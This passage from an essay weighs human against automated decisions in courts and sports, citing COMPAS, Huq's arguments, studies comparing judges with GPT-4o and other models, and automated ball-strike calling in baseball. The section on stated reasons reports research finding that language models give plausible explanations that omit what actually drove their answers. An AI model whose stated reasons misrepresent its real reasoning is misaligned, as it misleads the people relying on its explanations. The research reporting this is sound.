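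The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

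Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders and not him, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the scores. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have given the same sentence without the scores.

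But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that it relies on group data, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high.

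The ruling keeps a human in charge, but it does little to help a defendant challenge the decision. He can correct a wrong conviction on his record, but he can't argue that the formula gives convictions too much weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns that she should doubt the score, but not by how much.

### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most thorough argument against a general right to a human decision. He considers cases in which a government grants someone a benefit or uses coercion, and he examines and rejects four possible justifications for the right.

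American law promises people a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision in every case. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer errors than humans on tasks that both can do. A machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race, but he treats this as a separate problem of equality, which human judges have too.

People affected by a decision may have an interest in taking part in it, even if that doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest. The right to a lawyer, for example, mostly lets a defendant choose someone to speak for him. Huq also denies that a human is always more respectful than a machine, since an official who rushes through a welfare claimant's file may humiliate her more than software would. The claimant might also want mercy, but he argues that nobody has a right to it.

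Her other interest is in supplying facts that the machine lacks. Huq cites a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq is troubled by the case but thinks a right of appeal could produce more errors overall. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between their sentences grew sharply. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made risk scores less accurate.

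Huq adds that people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who deserve their refusals, would appeal too, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherine Taylors. Wealthier and better-educated people may also be more likely to appeal. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a new kind of fact makes no difference. And if a tool does overlook something important, Huq would rather fix the tool for everyone than correct one case at a time.

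People may feel that the state owes them reasons and should judge them as individuals. But police often stop people, and the Supreme Court often refuses to hear cases, without giving reasons, and a machine's designers build reasons into it when they choose its data and its goal. To examine individual judgment, Huq imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a better kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another color. Huq thinks courts need her kind of evidence to deter crime, since punishing people based on the odds gives nobody a reason to behave. But most government tools make predictions rather than assign guilt. Deterrence is also the state's interest, so he doesn't see why losing it should give the defendant grounds to complain.

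Cheap machine decisions might lead governments to use their power more often, for instance by sending out more armed drones. Officials might trust machines too much, organizations with a lot of data might gain power over everyone else, and the law might stop adapting to new cases. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks a right that scattered individuals have to assert is a poor remedy for any of them. Audits, for example, would be a better guard against too much trust.

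Huq still thinks machines shouldn't decide where the data are inadequate, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves moral judgment, as he thinks many questions that reach trial do. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision." The tool making the decision must have sound training data and meet the usual standards of its industry, and it should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which requires, for example, that about 20% of the people rated at a 20% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. The Psyche essay defends the same right and proposes enforcing it through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of a tool's errors.

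Coglianese agrees with Huq and suggests that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, similarly criticizes laws that require human involvement more strictly as the stakes rise, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields.

### Replies to Huq

Huq is right that appeals can add errors. They reduce errors only if the reviewer is right more often in the appealed cases than the machine was. Suppose a machine refuses housing aid to 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 50 appeal, along with 200 people it rightly refused, the machine was right in 200 of the 240 appealed cases, or 83%.

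| Reviewer's accuracy | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Errors left (from 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 20 | 34 |
| 80% | 32 | 40 | 58 |

Even the weaker reviewer may be worth having, because the errors aren't equally bad. Her reviews get housing for 32 eligible people and 40 ineligible ones. If leaving an eligible person without housing is more than 1.25 times as bad as housing an ineligible one, she does more good than harm.

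Huq's evidence about overrides also has little bearing on appeals like Catherine Taylor's. The probation officers mostly replaced a score with their own judgment, but a person who appeals can bring evidence the machine never had, such as proof that a criminal record belongs to someone else. Such proof is as clear as the hip cast in Meehl's example. It matters even when the list of relevant facts is fixed, because a rule that excludes people with drug convictions applies to Taylor only if the conviction is hers.

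A well-calibrated machine still makes errors, and its calibration gives no remedy to the people it misjudges. Huq points out that criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions, but courts let an innocent prisoner appeal, however low their overall error rate.

Audits and appeals can work together because auditors can use complaints to decide where to look, and Huq allows that individual reviews might help in this way. Michigan needed both, because having staff work with MiDAS wasn't enough to make the system acceptable. About 44% of their fraud findings were still false, though this was much better than MiDAS did alone.

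His hardest point to answer is that if well-off parents contest their children's grades and poorer parents don't, appeals could widen the gap between them even when the reviewer is always right. Free help with appeals or automatic review of every refusal would reduce this, but both cost money that an agency could spend on improving the tool.

These replies support a right to appeal, but not necessarily to a human. Unlike the prediction tools that Huq discussed in 2020, a language model can read a clinic's physiotherapy records and check whether they meet the insurer's rule. A second system, built independently of the first, could probably settle many factual appeals. A human reviewer matters more when the patient accepts the facts but says that the rule shouldn't apply to her.

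### When tennis players lost their appeal

Tennis used to have a challenge system much like the one baseball has now. Line judges made the calls, and from 2006 players at big tournaments could appeal some of them to Hawk-Eye's cameras. Now the cameras make every call at most big events, and players usually can't appeal, even on clay, where the ball's mark may show a call was wrong.

*No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026) describes a dispute in Madrid that spring, when the electronic line-calling system called a serve by Elena Rybakina's opponent an ace. Rybakina pointed to a mark clearly outside the line and asked the umpire to come and look, but the umpire said she wasn't allowed to overrule the computer. Rybakina had evidence and complained before the next point, but she had no reviewer who could change the result. Alexander Zverev and Luciano Darderi got the same answer at the same tournament,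 though Zverev still thinks electronic calling is "the right way to go forward."

In 2025, Wimbledon's first year without line judges, the machine failed in a different way. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal, at 4-4 in the first set, when Kartal hit a ball long. The system made no call because staff had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court. The umpire stopped play and, after learning that the system hadn't tracked the ball, ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost it and then the game. She later said the umpire had told her he also saw the ball out.

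The tournament found that the tracking had been off for one game and had missed three calls. The umpire had made two of them himself, although nobody had told him about the fault. Wimbledon then changed the system so that staff could no longer switch off the tracking by hand. Huq prefers this kind of remedy because it protects every later player, but it didn't give Pavlyuchenkova back the game she had lost, though she still won the match.

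Even if such errors are rare, an appeal can help when the reviewer is right more often than the machine in the disputed cases, though rarity makes that standard harder to meet. An umpire relying on eyesight probably can't meet it on a hard court when a ball lands two millimeters out, but on clay she may be able to when the mark is several centimeters out, provided she inspects the right one. The tours could limit her to overruling the system when the mark is clear of the line by much more than the system's margin of error, about three millimeters. At Wimbledon there was no measurement, so the umpire's own view was the best evidence available.

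An appeal is therefore worth having, even against a very accurate machine, if someone can detect the machine's errors. A defendant jailed before trial usually can't show that a forecast was wrong, but he can show that a missed hearing on his record was someone else's, and he should have a quick way to do so. Finding out whether the formula gives missed hearings too much weight, however, would take an audit of thousands of cases.

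## Discretion: departing from the rule and giving reasons

A patient may accept every fact in her file and still argue that her insurer's rule about physiotherapy shouldn't apply to her, because her knee is too damaged for exercise to help. She is asking the reviewer to use discretion and make an exception, which a reviewer who can only check facts against the rule can't do.

### Rules and standards

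Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by how much judgment they leave to the person applying them. "Drive no faster than 65 miles an hour" is a rule. "Drive no faster than is reasonable and prudent" is a standard, which Montana used for daytime driving from 1995 until the state's supreme court found it too vague in 1998. Anyone with a radar gun can apply the rule, but legislators had to write it before they knew the cases. A man who drives at 80 on an empty road to get a bleeding passenger to a hospital breaks the rule, while a man who drives at 65 in thick fog does not. A judge applying the standard can decide both cases sensibly, but each judge also decides what is reasonable.

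The argument from discretion starts from the fact that no legislature can foresee every case, so any rule it writes will sometimes give a result it would have rejected. A good judge notices this and departs from the rule, or uses the discretion that a standard allows. If accuracy means following the law as written, a machine that always does so will score higher than this judge and still be a worse judge. That would undermine the first premise of the argument for replacement.

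At his 2005 confirmation hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to umpires, who "don't make the rules; they apply them." But in his 2023 report, he contrasted calls on tennis serves with the gray areas of the law.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to remove the need to choose between the two. A machine could turn a broad goal into a "micro-directive," such as a speed limit for one driver on one road in today's weather. That limit would account for the fog, but it would help the man with the bleeding passenger only if somebody had already decided how much danger to other drivers his emergency justifies.

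### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether judges depart from the law for good reasons. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, they gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an army that committed atrocities. The question on appeal was whether the crime requires "specific direction," meaning help directed at the crimes themselves.

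The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four versions of the case:

- *Precedent.* Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction isn't required, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it is required, which supported reversing it.
- *Sympathy.* The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

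The defendant's behavior after the war had little to do with whether he committed a crime during it, so a judge who simply followed the law would have decided based on the precedent, not on that behavior. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. Posner and Saran (2026; working paper 2025), in *Judge AI*, ran each version of the case 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The file was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

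The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| | Horvat, precedent for conviction | Vuković, precedent for conviction | Horvat, precedent for reversal | Vuković, precedent for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40% | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Students | 91% | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% | 80% | 72% |

The precedent influenced the students and GPT-4o, but the defendant's character made little difference to them. The reverse was true of the judges, who upheld Vuković's conviction 37 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The gap was 45 points before Spamann and Klöhn corrected the answers of three judges whose decisions contradicted their written reasons. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more.

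With 31 judges, only about eight read each version. But in *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) ran a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect any effect of precedent. They estimated that precedent mattered less than irrelevant facts about the defendant, and less than whether the judge had seen a short, medium or long prison term as a starting point.

### A car accident

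Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 U.S. federal judges a case more typical of their work than a war crimes appeal. A woman was badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had already valued her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which law applied.

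Klerman and Spamann told some of them to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. They told the others to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which has a standard. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and the precedents pointed to the state where both friends lived. The accident happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other. Klerman and Spamann also varied which state was the site of the accident and whether the driver or the injured woman was the more sympathetic character. Combined with the choice of rule or standard, this made eight versions.

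In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the same materials 25 times to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result, as the original researchers defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Posner and Saran also tested seven other models.

| | Followed the law |
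|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends lived. It therefore followed South Dakota's standard every time but never followed Wyoming's rule, making the same mistake consistently.

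Of the 13 judges who applied the rule, 10 were correct, compared with 22 of the 48 who applied the standard. The difference could be due to chance because so few judges had the rule, but it fits the usual view that standards constrain judges less than rules do.

### What the judges' departures achieved

Posner and Saran are reluctant to conclude that the machine is the better judge. In *Judge AI* they suggest that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength," because departing from rules lets judges avoid absurd or unpopular results and keep the public's confidence. They are open to seeing the New York bail decisions the same way. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like a law student. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

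Most people wouldn't, but that is partly because students have never run a trial or questioned a witness, skills that neither experiment tested. Anyone who infers that GPT-4o judged this appeal badly has to assume that the professionals judged it well, which is the point in dispute. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias.

The details of the war crimes case don't suggest wise mercy. Judges who wanted to spare a repentant man should have been most willing to do so when the precedent gave them legal grounds. But they reversed Horvat's conviction 60% of the time when the precedent was against him and only 17% of the time when it favored him. Posner and Saran suspect that the small sample explains this anomaly. They may be right, but in that case chance may also explain some of the judges' apparent mercy. Remorse is also normally a reason to shorten a sentence, not to acquit. And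 because Horvat was a Croat and Vuković a Serb, prejudice could explain some of the difference in how the judges treated them.

The accident case offers more support for discretion. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. They may have thought it unjust for an arbitrary limit to cost an injured woman $500,000. If so, their view has support, since courts in fourteen states have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

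The judges' written opinions make this explanation less convincing. Of the 29 who departed from the law as the researchers defined it, 26 were applying South Dakota's standard. The driver had moved after the accident, and 14 of those 26 mistakenly looked at where the friends lived at the time of the lawsuit instead of at the time of the crash. Ten of the 29 wrongly imposed the cap, so a dislike of caps can't explain their decisions. Only the two Wyoming judges who wrongly refused to apply Kansas law openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap, which is what good judges do according to the argument from discretion.

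Some of the other departures may not have been errors. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law always requires a judge to choose the state where both people live. One judge they quote chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, which is a reasonable way to apply a standard. But the same judge guessed that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, although the file said he had lived there all his life.

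So the evidence gives some support for letting judges depart from rules openly and for a stated reason, but little for most of the departures these judges made.

### Noise in sentencing

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes a general case against leaving so much to individual judgment. By "noise" they mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. One of their main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges were unanimous in only three cases on whether to send the offender to prison. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. In one case the average was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

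Noise adds to error even if nobody knows the right sentence. Suppose the right sentence in a case is *t* years and the judges' sentences average *m* years. If one squares each judge's error and takes the average,

average squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + variance of the judges' sentences.

The first term is bias, the error the judges share, and the variance is noise. In the 1981 study, the standard deviation of the judges' sentences was about 3.4 years, so the variance was about 11.6. If the judges were two years too harsh on average, their average squared error would be 4 + 11.6 = 15.6. A machine that always imposed their average sentence would have a squared error of 4. The machine's error would be smaller than the judges' whatever the right sentence was.

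*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. It found that every language model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. That is plausible if each case has one right sentence and large errors are much worse than small ones. But a model that stays close to the average also copies any bias the judges share. A judge who notices something that all the others missed will also be far from the average, and defenders of discretion most want to keep judges like her.

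The judges in the 1981 study all read the same descriptions of the offenders, so defenders can't explain the results by saying that some judges knew more. They can still argue that a written description leaves out too much. Roberts made this point about sentencing in his 2023 report. A judge has to gauge whether a defendant's apology is sincere, and may learn something from a shaking hand or a change in tone. But Roberts didn't show that judges read these signs correctly. When the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006, they found that people told lies from truths only about 54% of the time.

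Machines can be inconsistent too. When Posner and Saran later repeated their GPT-4o runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

### Telling a machine to be fair

If rigidity is a machine's only fault as a judge, telling it to consider fairness might fix the problem. Posner and Saran tried this with GPT-4o in the war crimes case. They told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and asked it to do the same. The difference between Horvat and Vuković still had no clear effect, and now the precedent had none either. They also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges are, and often should be, influenced by morality and policy as well as legal rules. It upheld Horvat's conviction every time and gave policy reasons for doing so.

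*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found a similar problem in a much larger study. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment used short stories in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

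A judge who hears the insurance patient's appeal should consider both the physiotherapy rule and her knee. These models seemed to switch between the two, which is a more serious fault than preferring rules.

Newer models may do better. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments come closest to the benchmark's preferred answer, to rigid rule-following, or to discretion with no grounding in the law. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 91% came closest to the preferred answer, 5% to rigid rule-following and 4% to ungrounded discretion. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the figures were 34%, 20% and 45%, so its most common fault was ungrounded discretion. The scores measure good judgment only if the benchmark's preferred answers strike the right balance between rules and discretion. But they make it hard to argue that language models can only follow rules rigidly.

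### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh would settle such questions by results. If a system reliably writes opinions that people find sound, he thinks courts should accept it, however it produces them. In his proposed test, about ten ordinary judges and a machine write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because courts can't fill every vacancy with people that good.

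Volokh judges a legal opinion by whether it persuades the panel. He reasons that if a machine can write a persuasive argument for either side, it can also pick the more persuasive one. In his view, a panel that is persuaded by the argument for a result has in effect agreed that the result is right. This test allows for discretion, since a good argument for departing from a rule can also persuade. In *404 Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) replies that a machine may sound exactly like a judge and still be unable to take on the role.

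The war crimes experiment shows a more practical weakness in the test. The judges' opinions discussed precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, but none mentioned sympathy for the defendant. A panel could have found all of them persuasive without suspecting that the defendant's character had affected the results. The effect could be found only by changing the defendant and keeping everything else the same. Volokh's contest would need to include pairs of cases that differ only in this way, for the human judges as well as the machine.

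### Judgment of one's own case

Some arguments for human discretion don't depend on better results. One appeals to *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person's case on its own merits, without generalizing from other people's. A statistical tool can't do this, because it can only base its predictions about a defendant on how people with similar records behaved. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, therefore sees individual justice as a reason to keep a human involved, though he recognizes that it can conflict with consistency.

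Human judges generalize too. A judge who doubts that a man who missed three hearings will appear for a fourth is relying on what she knows about other defendants. The stronger version of Binns's point is that she can also recognize that a fact matters when nobody has listed it in advance, such as the man having dialysis on all three hearing dates. A language model can also take the dialysis into account if somebody tells it, but a points score can't, so individual justice is a better argument against scores than against language models.

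Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike a machine, a judge or juror could one day be a defendant. Their argument would apply even if the machine made better decisions. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, thinks that an AI system can't appreciate the gravity of sentencing someone, as Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*.

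Role reversal explains the appeal of juries better than the appeal of judges. A federal judge is very unlikely to face a bail hearing for burglary, and she may find it easier to imagine herself in some defendants' place than in others'. Researchers have found that judges sometimes rule more favorably for people who share their demographic characteristics. Legislators who vote for a bail formula could themselves be arrested and have it applied to them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could fairly answer that legislators vote without having to face the people they are sending to jail. In that case, their argument is mainly about equality between the judge and the judged, and someone who values that equality could accept a few more errors to keep it.

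### Stated reasons and real ones

People also want the reasons given in a judgment to be the ones that produced it. Posner doubts that this is true of an AI's reasons, but the experiments give as much cause to doubt that it is true of judges' reasons. In the war crimes case, 61% of the judges mentioned precedent, although it had no detectable effect on their decisions. None mentioned sympathy, which apparently did affect their decisions. GPT-4o mentioned precedent 99% of the time, and precedent did influence its decisions.

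In the accident case, GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska law 21 times under South Dakota's standard. In seven of those decisions, it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as part of its reasoning. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice in the same situation mentioned the cap. Either it didn't influence them or they didn't admit that it did.

Still, GPT-4o's reasons weren't reliable evidence of what determined its decisions. When Posner and Saran asked it for a realist decision, they got the same result with new reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models example multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A," then gave them new questions. The models became more likely to choose "A" and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

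A judge's reasons are useful even if they don't reveal a motive. A higher court can check whether they support the result, and lawyers can hold the judge to them in the next case. They are much less useful for detecting bias. Bias is easier to detect in a machine, because an auditor can run the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's nationality, which wouldn't work with a judge who remembers the first version.

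### Close cases

Posner's wish for a human to flip the coin applies to cases that could reasonably go either way. Neither a human nor a machine can be more accurate in those cases, so the machine loses its main advantage. Human judges will also decide them differently from one another. Posner and Saran see some value in this variety, which they compare to a hive mind, and doubt that a language model can replicate it. If one judge applies Kansas law and another applies Nebraska law to the same sort of accident, a higher court can compare their reasons and settle the question. If every court used the same model, they might all choose the same law, and no conflicting decisions would alert the higher court to the question.

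Whoever loses before the question is settled bears the cost, which for the injured woman would be $500,000. Such losses may be justified as part of working out what the law should be, and the courts could reduce them by resolving conflicts quickly. But the 14 judges who looked at the wrong date had misread the test, not made a judgment call in a close case. A machine that pointed out the right date would have left them free to use their discretion on the question that was still open.

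## The human element in sport

People who want umpires to keep calling balls and strikes usually appeal to "the human element" rather than to discretion. A pitch either touched the strike zone or it didn't, and nobody wants the umpire to be lenient with a struggling batter. Detroit Tigers manager A.J. Hinch used the phrase "the human element" in April 2026 when he said he hoped the machine wouldn't take over completely, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026).

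The phrase can mean several things:

- Players have skills that work only on an official they can fool.
- Disputed calls make the game more exciting.
- Umpires have always called the pitches.
- Players learn something by putting up with bad luck.
- People simply prefer a person to a machine.

Some of these reasons for keeping human officials are not reasons to accept wrong calls. In *Why You Don’t Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating* (2019), the philosopher Bordner asks whether defenders of human officials would prefer a machine that often makes mistakes or a human who is nearly perfect. Anyone who thinks mistakes teach players humility should choose the machine, while anyone who just wants a human umpire should choose the human and can consistently want every call to be right.

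### How the automated zone works

Twelve cameras around the field track each pitch. A computer compares the ball's position with an upright rectangle over the middle of home plate. The rectangle is 17 inches wide, the same as the plate. Its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom is at 27%, so MLB has independent testers measure every player. For a six-foot batter, the rectangle runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

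Umpires had learned a different strike zone from the one the machine uses. The rulebook defined it as the three-dimensional space over the plate, from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his pants, as he stood ready to swing. A sharp curveball could clip the front of that space at the knees and drop below it before reaching the middle of the plate. That pitch was a strike under the old definition, but the machine calls it a ball.

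*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-grading website Umpire Scorecards, treats the machine's rectangular zone as a new definition of a strike. In the website's view, ball and strike calls had no ground truth before 2026 because nobody had settled exactly where the zone's edges were, so the website counted only near-certain errors against umpires. Now that the machine can overturn a call, the website grades umpires by the machine's zone, with no margin for error.

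The machine does well partly because the league redefined a strike as something cameras measure easily. But most of the umpires' errors would be errors under either definition. Umpire Scorecards estimated that switching to the new rectangle lowered their accuracy by only about half a percentage point, not counting the effect of removing the margin.

### What the league tried, and what people wanted

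The league began testing the machine in the minor leagues in 2021 and tried two ways of using it in Triple-A, the level just below the majors. Under full automation, the machine calls every pitch, and the umpire hears the result through an earpiece and announces it. Under the challenge system, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal the umpire's call, and he must do so immediately, without help from the bench, by tapping his cap or helmet.

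When the league polled Triple-A players and staff, the most popular choice was a human umpire whose calls could be challenged. Human umpires alone came second and full automation came last, so most of them wanted a person to make the first call. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the result, because the league tested both the challenge system and full automation in Triple-A, and the calls affect these people's careers. But the poll doesn't show why they wanted a person. A catcher may have been thinking of his job, and a pitcher may have disliked the machine's strike zone.

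A joint committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system in September 2025. The vote was reportedly 9 to 2, though MLB's announcement gave no count. If so, at least three of the five non-owners voted in favor. The owners had enough votes to pass it alone, so the result is weak evidence of what the players wanted. Better evidence is Commissioner Rob Manfred's statement that the players' "strong preference" for challenges over full automation was a key factor.

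The umpires may have preferred full automation. Ibarra (2025), in *Rob Manfred*, reports that they did, but the remark he quotes is more cautious. Manfred thought they were "more receptive" to it, because if the machine calls every pitch, "nobody knows what he would have called." A successful challenge, by contrast, shows a full stadium that the umpire was wrong. If Manfred is right, baseball kept the human element even though the umpires were more willing than the players to give it up.

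### The wrong calls that remain

The accuracy that the league gives up is fairly easy to estimate:

1. Three weeks into the 2026 season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* counted 4.05 challenges a game, or 2.6% of all ball-strike calls. That implies about 156 calls a game.
2. The league put umpires' accuracy at 93.5% for the first two weeks, according to Bleacher Report. An error rate of 6.5% means about 10.1 missed calls a game.
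3. Over the whole season, players made 4.35 challenges a game and won 54% of them, which corrected about 2.3 calls.

Challenges raised accuracy from 93.5% to about 95%, which left about 7.8 wrong calls a game, or roughly 19,000 over a season of 2,430 games.

The error rate is the least reliable number here because it comes from two weeks in spring. If umpires improved to 94% over the season, they missed about nine calls a game, and seven went uncorrected. Bordner puts the accuracy of an earlier tracking system at 99%, and at that rate full automation would still leave one or two wrong calls a game. The league would then be giving up about six correct calls a game rather than eight.

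Most of the errors are small. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* grouped calls from 2025 by how far the pitch was from the edge of the strike zone. When the pitch was more than a ball's width from the edge, inside or outside the zone, umpires were right 99.73% of the time and missed one such call every four games. When it was closer, they were right 82.2% of the time.

A narrowly wrong call can still lose a team a run, and players leave many of these calls unchallenged even when they have challenges left. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, calculates how many runs each catcher could have gained by challenging every wrong call that hurt his team while it still had a challenge. The average catcher gained 40% of those runs.

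### What the limit on challenges buys

Limiting challenges saves a little time. Each challenge takes about 15 seconds, and together they now take up about a minute of the average game. If there were no limit and players made 20 challenges a game, the total would be five minutes. Full automation would add no time, so the wish for shorter games is a reason to limit challenges but not to prefer them to full automation.

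Manfred gave a different reason at the All-Star break in July 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that he said the league had never promised to get everything right and wanted players to be able to revisit a call at an important moment. For now, he said, the league is "letting the dust settle" instead of automating the call on every pitch.

The limit also gives players a new skill to master. A batter who thinks a first-inning strike was low has about a second to decide whether to risk one of his team's two challenges. The New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, called this "a new muscle for players to learn," according to the Associated Press. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49% and pitchers 40%. J.T. Realmuto, a catcher for Philadelphia, won 81%. Over the season, challenges gained Cincinnati a net 16.8 runs and lost Cleveland a net 13.4. Ten runs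 are usually worth about one win, so the difference between the two teams was about three wins.

But a team that wasted both challenges early can lose on an obviously wrong call in the ninth inning, the kind of mistake the system is meant to fix.

### Pitch framing

The limit also protects *pitch framing*, an older skill that full automation would make useless. When a pitch arrives an inch outside, a good catcher receives it smoothly and eases his glove toward the plate, so that the umpire behind him thinks he saw a strike. The 30 best framers gained their teams an average of 0.704 runs per 100 innings in 2025 and 0.565 early in 2026, according to TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026). For a catcher who plays 1,000 innings in a season, that is a drop from about seven runs to fewer than six.

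Pitch framing was probably losing value before any player could challenge a call. FanSided (2026) reports that strikes called just outside the zone fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025, and suggests that umpires adjusted because they knew the machine was coming. According to FanGraphs, a more direct cause is that in 2025 the league reduced the margin of error it allowed when grading umpires.

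Pitch framing, the catcher's skill of making a pitch look like a strike, is the strongest argument for accepting some wrong calls to preserve the human element. Sport exists largely to display skill, and catchers practice framing for years, but it only works if the umpire can make mistakes.

One objection to framing is that the catcher gains a strike by misleading the umpire rather than by beating the batter, as a pitcher does when he disguises a curveball. Soccer players who pretend to be fouled do much the same thing, and referees can show them a yellow card. Defenders of framing could reply that baseball's rules allow it, that fans admire it, and that a sport may decide for itself which tricks to reward.

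That reply is fair, but it leaves out the batter. Recognizing in less than half a second that a pitch will miss by an inch, and not swinging, is also a remarkable skill, and successful framing penalizes the batter for it. Baseball therefore has to choose how much to reward each skill. It could reasonably keep framing and accept some wrong calls as a result.

### Drama, tradition and bad luck

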